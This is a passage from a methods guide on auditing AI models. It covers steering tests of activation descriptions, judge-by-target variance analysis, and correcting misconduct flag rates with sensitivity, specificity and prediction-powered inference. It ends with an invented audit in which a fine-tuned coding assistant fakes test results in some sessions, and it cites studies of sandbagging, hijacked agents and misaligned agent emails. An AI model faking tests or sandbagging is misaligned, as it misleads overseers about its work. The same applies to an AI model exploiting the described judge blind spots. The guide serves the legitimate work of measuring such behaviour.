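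Better controls can show that the content of an edit matters. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and edited its descriptions at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning to say either that the model would doubt its work or that it would continue. At ordinary breaks, the doubt edit raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, while the continue edit and a random vector of equal length each gave 6.5%. At breaks where the model was about to write "Wait", the continue edit lowered the share from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector lowered it only to 94.1%.

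Vitenko kept the steering strength low in this test because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. An edit that works at one point in a reasoning trace can fail when applied more broadly. Vitenko averaged the doubt edit over 35 points in one trace and applied the result throughout new traces, but it did not detectably increase doubt.

Even well-controlled steering may not test the verbalizer. The reconstructor computes the steering vector from the two texts alone, so the target's activation affects it only through the original description. Vitenko did not check whether hand-written texts would work as well. An auditor can check this by making the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation. If the steering is just as effective, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into useful vectors, but it is no evidence that the original description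 was correct.

To test the description itself, the auditor needs an experiment in which rival descriptions predict different results. In the reward example, the auditor could keep the vector and change the question:

| What the vector may have done | If the user allows any number | If the user asks which numbers earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Made the target treat even numbers as penalized | More odd numbers than without the formula | The answer changes to match the penalty |
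| Weakened the formula's influence | About the same mix as without the formula | The answer becomes less certain |
| Made odd numbers more likely as answers | More odd numbers than without the formula | The answer stays the same |

If more than one description remains possible, the auditor should word the finding to cover all of them. For example, "Information about the reward at this token affects which number the target gives" would cover every row of the table except the last.

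## Estimating the tool's share and reporting it

No check removes a tool's influence completely, but an auditor can often estimate its size. For scores, the auditor can run several tools on several targets and see how much of the variation comes from the tools. For rates, such as the share of transcripts with misconduct, the auditor can measure how often the tool is wrong and adjust the rate accordingly.

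### Several tools on several targets

In a *crossed design*, every tool scores every target on the same scenarios. Each score is the sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + target effect + tool effect + interaction + noise

The target effect is how far a target's average score lies from the overall mean, and the tool effect is defined the same way for a tool. The interaction is the amount by which one tool scores one target higher or lower than these two effects predict. Noise is the variation between repeated runs.

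In this invented example, three judges score three targets for deception on a scale from 0 to 100. Each score is an average over enough runs to make noise negligible.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 14 | 20 | 26 | 20 |
| Target B | 20 | 26 | 44 | 30 |
| Target C | 38 | 44 | 38 | 40 |
| Average | 24 | 30 | 36 | 30 |

Target C has an effect of +10 and judge 3 has an effect of +6, so the predicted score for the pair is 30 + 10 + 6 = 46. The actual score is 38, so the interaction is −8. For target B and judge 3, the predicted score is 36 and the actual score is 44, so the interaction is +8.

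Judge 2 scores every target six points higher than judge 1, but this constant difference cancels when targets are compared, and both judges put C 18 points above B. Judge 3 puts C six points below B, which is an interaction between judge and target and doesn't cancel. This could happen if C and judge 3 came from the same company and the judge missed deception written in a familiar style. The table alone can't show which judge is right.

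To find each part's share of the variation, the auditor squares the effects and adds them up over the nine cells. This gives 600 for the targets, 216 for the judges and 192 for the interaction, or 60%, 21% and 19% of the total. Sarkar's F-statistics for image generators use a similar split. The shares apply only to these targets and judges, and more similar targets would account for a smaller share.

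Interactions can be just as large in practice. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions of the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, and each model judged all five sets of answers, including its own. By the same calculation, about 43% of the variation in the 25 average scores comes from the targets, 35% from the judges and 22% from the interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place when it was the judge and came last when any of the other four judged.

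*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) fits all the effects in one regression, with terms for the grader, the target and each combination of the two, and estimates an uncertainty range for every term. The auditor can include human readers as additional graders to see whether the model graders are stricter than people on average or only with certain targets.

### Why more scenarios don't help

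Auditors usually respond to uncertain scores by running more scenarios, which does not reduce the interaction. Suppose each of n_j tools scores every target on n_i scenarios. The error variance in comparing targets is proportional to

V_scenario/n_i + V_tool/n_j + V_rest/(n_i n_j),

where V_scenario is the variance of the interaction between targets and scenarios, V_tool is that of the interaction between targets and tools, and V_rest is everything else. With one tool, the middle term stays the same however many scenarios the auditor adds. In the invented example, more runs with judge 3 would only confirm that it puts C below B.

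Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured these variances with 42 systems and nine judges, one of them deliberately weak. When one judge scored MT-Bench answers from 0 to 5, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with 80. All 17 published improvements that Anand found on this benchmark were smaller than that. A set of six current judges agreed more about the systems than the nine did, so these limits depend on the choice of judges.

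Changing the question judges are asked can help more than adding judges. In a smaller test, Anand asked judges which of two responses was better, and the interaction almost disappeared. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so the auditor has to run every comparison in both orders.

An auditor who can't have every judge score every scenario can rotate the judges, so that each scores an equal share. Zhu and colleagues compared rotation with using a single judge for the same total number of judgments. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of trials with rotation and 51% with a single judge.

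Repeated runs are needed to separate the interaction from noise, and each run has to generate a new answer. Anand found that a caching service had returned a stored copy of the first answer for 99.8% of repeated calls, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

The design can't detect a bias that all the tools share. If every judge misses the same kind of deception in target C, the analysis counts this as a low target effect. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as human labels, can reveal the bias.

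### From flags to prevalence

When a judge flags transcripts for misconduct, the flag rate mixes real cases with false alarms. *Sensitivity* is the judge's hit rate, here counted over transcripts, and *specificity* is 1 minus its false alarm rate. Together with the prevalence, the share of transcripts that contain misconduct, they determine the flag rate:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

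Solving for prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 80%. If its specificity is 95%, the prevalence is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. If its specificity is 90%, the prevalence is 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9%. Lowering the specificity by five points cuts the estimate by more than two thirds.

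False alarms matter most when misconduct is rare. A judge with the rates that Hall and Thompson found for sandbagging catches 80% of real cases and flags 5% of clean transcripts. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct, the judge flags 80 of those and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 14% of its flags are correct.

A tool's specificity also depends on which clean transcripts it is measured on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that distinguishes attacks from other runs fairly well (AUC 0.879). When 2% of runs were attacks, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of the harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. An auditor who measures specificity on easy transcripts will therefore overestimate the prevalence in harder ones.

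The auditor also has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of labeled transcripts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a 95% confidence interval that accounts for this. Suppose the judge flagged 120 of 1,000 transcripts and, in a separate test, flagged 80 of 100 transcripts with misconduct and 5 of 100 without. The corrected estimate is about 9%, with an interval from about 2% to 15%.

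If the judge read 100,000 transcripts, the range would narrow only to between 2% and 14%. Testing the judge on 400 clean transcripts instead of 100, with the same error rate, would narrow it to between 5% and 13%. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, more automated judgments can't remove the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten transcripts of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

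A weak judge makes the range much wider. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 language models for authoritarian views. It counted a written answer to a survey statement as authoritarian only if three judges agreed. This panel caught 38% of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The correction divides by 0.38 − 0.03 = 0.35, which nearly triples any error in the flag rate. The corrected rate for the model EuroLLM was 52%, with a range from 33% to 100%. That range is too wide for a precise estimate, but it represents EuroLLM more fairly than the raw flag rate would.

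### Using a small sample of human labels

The auditor can also correct the flag rate directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. In *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), people label a random sample of the transcripts that the judge reads. The auditor then subtracts the judge's average error in that sample:

estimate = judge's rate overall − (judge's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

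*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the approach as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias, whereas most earlier work tried to build better judges.

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 transcripts, and people read a random sample of 300. They find misconduct in 27, or 9%. The judge flagged 36 of the same 300, or 12%, which were 21 of the 27 real cases and 15 false alarms. Subtracting the judge's overcount in the sample from its rate on all the transcripts gives an estimate of 12% − (12% − 9%) = 9%.

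A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The auditor picks the value that gives the narrowest range, about 0.54 here. In this example, all the methods give the same estimate but different approximate ranges:

| Method | Estimate | 95% range |
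|---|---|---|
| The 300 human labels alone | 9% | 5.8% to 12.2% |
| Sensitivity and specificity from the same labels | 9% | 5.0% to 13.0% |
| PPI | 9% | 6.0% to 12.0% |
| PPI++ | 9% | 6.5% to 11.5% |

The order of the last three agrees with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that with large samples PPI is more precise than the correction from sensitivity and specificity. That correction is still useful when the labeled transcripts are not a random sample. If misconduct occurs in 1% of transcripts, 300 random ones contain about three real cases, so the auditor may need to collect more elsewhere. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when misconduct is more or less common in the labeled set than in the audited transcripts, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI can be biased when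 the prevalence differs.

A third option is to sample flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), people checked 600 posts that a language model had flagged as disclosures and 361 that it had not. They confirmed 463 of the flagged posts (77%) and found disclosures in 6 of the unflagged ones (1.7%). If the model had flagged 12% of all posts, the prevalence would be 0.12 × 0.77 + 0.88 × 0.017, or about 10.7%. The paper calls the 1.7% a false negative rate, but it is the share of unflagged posts that were disclosures. With 12% of posts flagged, the model would have missed about 14% of all disclosures.

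*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives practical rules for comparing groups. The auditor should choose items for labeling at random and label at least 30 in each group. Any adjustments to the judge's prompt should be made using different items, because reusing the labeled sample will make the judge look too accurate. If the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is below about 0.2, the judge adds too little to be worth using. In the 300-transcript example, the squared correlation is 0.41, which makes the 300 labels as informative as about 490 labels without a judge.

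Arawjo also warns that high agreement is no reason to skip the correction. In one demonstration with simulated data, a judge scored long answers higher, and the treatment made answers better but shorter. The judge's scores agreed closely with people's overall (0.83 on a standard measure), but they showed no difference between the groups. After correction with 15 labels per group, the treatment group scored 1.43 points higher out of 25, with a range from 0.53 to 2.32.

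A single agreement figure also combines false alarms with misses. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that 12.6% of 2,583 emails between AI agents were misaligned, with a range of 8.9% to 16.6%. The judge agreed with one author's labels on 46 of 50 emails. If those 50 were typical, only about six were misaligned, which is too few to estimate how many the judge misses. All three judges in the study flagged emails less often than the author did, so by the author's standard the true rate may be higher.

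### Error rates measured on another target

Labeling is expensive, so auditors may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every target. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions with known answers, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

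| | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge could hardly tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than guessing. Using the same error rates for both models made the raw result worse, and the 95% range of −49 to −19 didn't show the problem. Using separate labels for each model gave the right direction, but the estimate was too high, and the true lead was just below its range of 5.9 to 23.7.

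In math, the judge's error rates did not differ clearly between the models, yet the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. Finding no significant difference in the error rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them. When the judge is poor or its error rates are unstable, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than searching for the correction with the most favorable result.

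Rates measured on planted behaviors may not carry over to a real target. The auditor can label a sample from the real target to measure false alarms, but usually can't find enough real cases of the behavior to measure sensitivity well.

### Reporting a range

A 95% range covers the chance involved in sampling. It doesn't cover the possibility that the error rates come from the wrong kind of transcript. For that, the auditor can repeat the calculation with every error rate that seems plausible. With a flag rate of 12%, the prevalence would be:

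| | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity 95% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 8.2% |
| Specificity 90% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Specificity 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who considers specificities of 90% to 95% plausible should report the prevalence as 2.5% to 10.8%, before adding sampling uncertainty. The auditor should also report that false alarms could account for every flag if the specificity were 88%, so that readers can judge how secure the finding is. In this case, labeling more clean transcripts would improve the estimate most, since specificity affects the result much more than sensitivity does.

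### A worked audit report

In this invented example, a company has fine-tuned a coding assistant, and the auditor's first draft of the finding reads, "The assistant knowingly fakes test results in 12% of coding sessions when it expects nobody to check."

The report first describes the tools, giving the exact version and prompt of each model. An auditing agent from one outside company ran the sessions, and a judge from another flagged them. Neither company supplied training data for the assistant. An activation oracle described what the assistant was processing. It was built from the version of the assistant before fine-tuning and trained on that version's activations.

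The auditor ran 10,000 sessions in each of five conditions. In each condition, people labeled 300 random sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the auditor corrected the judge's rate with PPI++.

| Check | Result | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels for the original sessions | The judge caught 21 of 27 real cases and raised 15 false alarms. The corrected rate is 9% (6.5% to 11.5%). | 9% replaces 12%. |
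| Same tasks with the version before fine-tuning | 3% (1% to 5%) | The rate rose by about 6 points (3 to 9). |
| Second auditing agent, from another company | 14% (11% to 17%) | The rate depends on the agent, so the report gives both. |
| Prompt adds that a reviewer will check the tests | 8% (6% to 10%) | There is no clear change, so "when it expects nobody to check" has no support. |
| Prompt leaves out "all tests must pass" | 4% (2% to 6%) | This instruction makes faking more common. |
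| Oracle compared with a text-only baseline | The oracle reported that the assistant expected no check in 40% of flagged sessions, and the baseline did in 38%. | The activations add no evidence about what the assistant expected. |

The report then lists the remaining explanations. The assistant may not recognize that writing the expected answers into the code counts as faking, so the report must drop the word "knowingly". The fine-tuned version may also keep working on hard tasks where the earlier version gave up, which would give it more chances to fake a result. Finally, both agents invented their tasks, and real users may bring easier ones.

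The final wording is: "In simulated coding sessions, the assistant faked test results in about 9% of sessions with one auditing agent (range 6.5% to 11.5%) and about 14% with another (11% to 17%). With the first agent, the version of the assistant before fine-tuning faked results in about 3% (1% to 5%). Telling the assistant that all tests must pass made faking more common. We did not establish whether the assistant fakes results knowingly, or how often it fakes them with real users."
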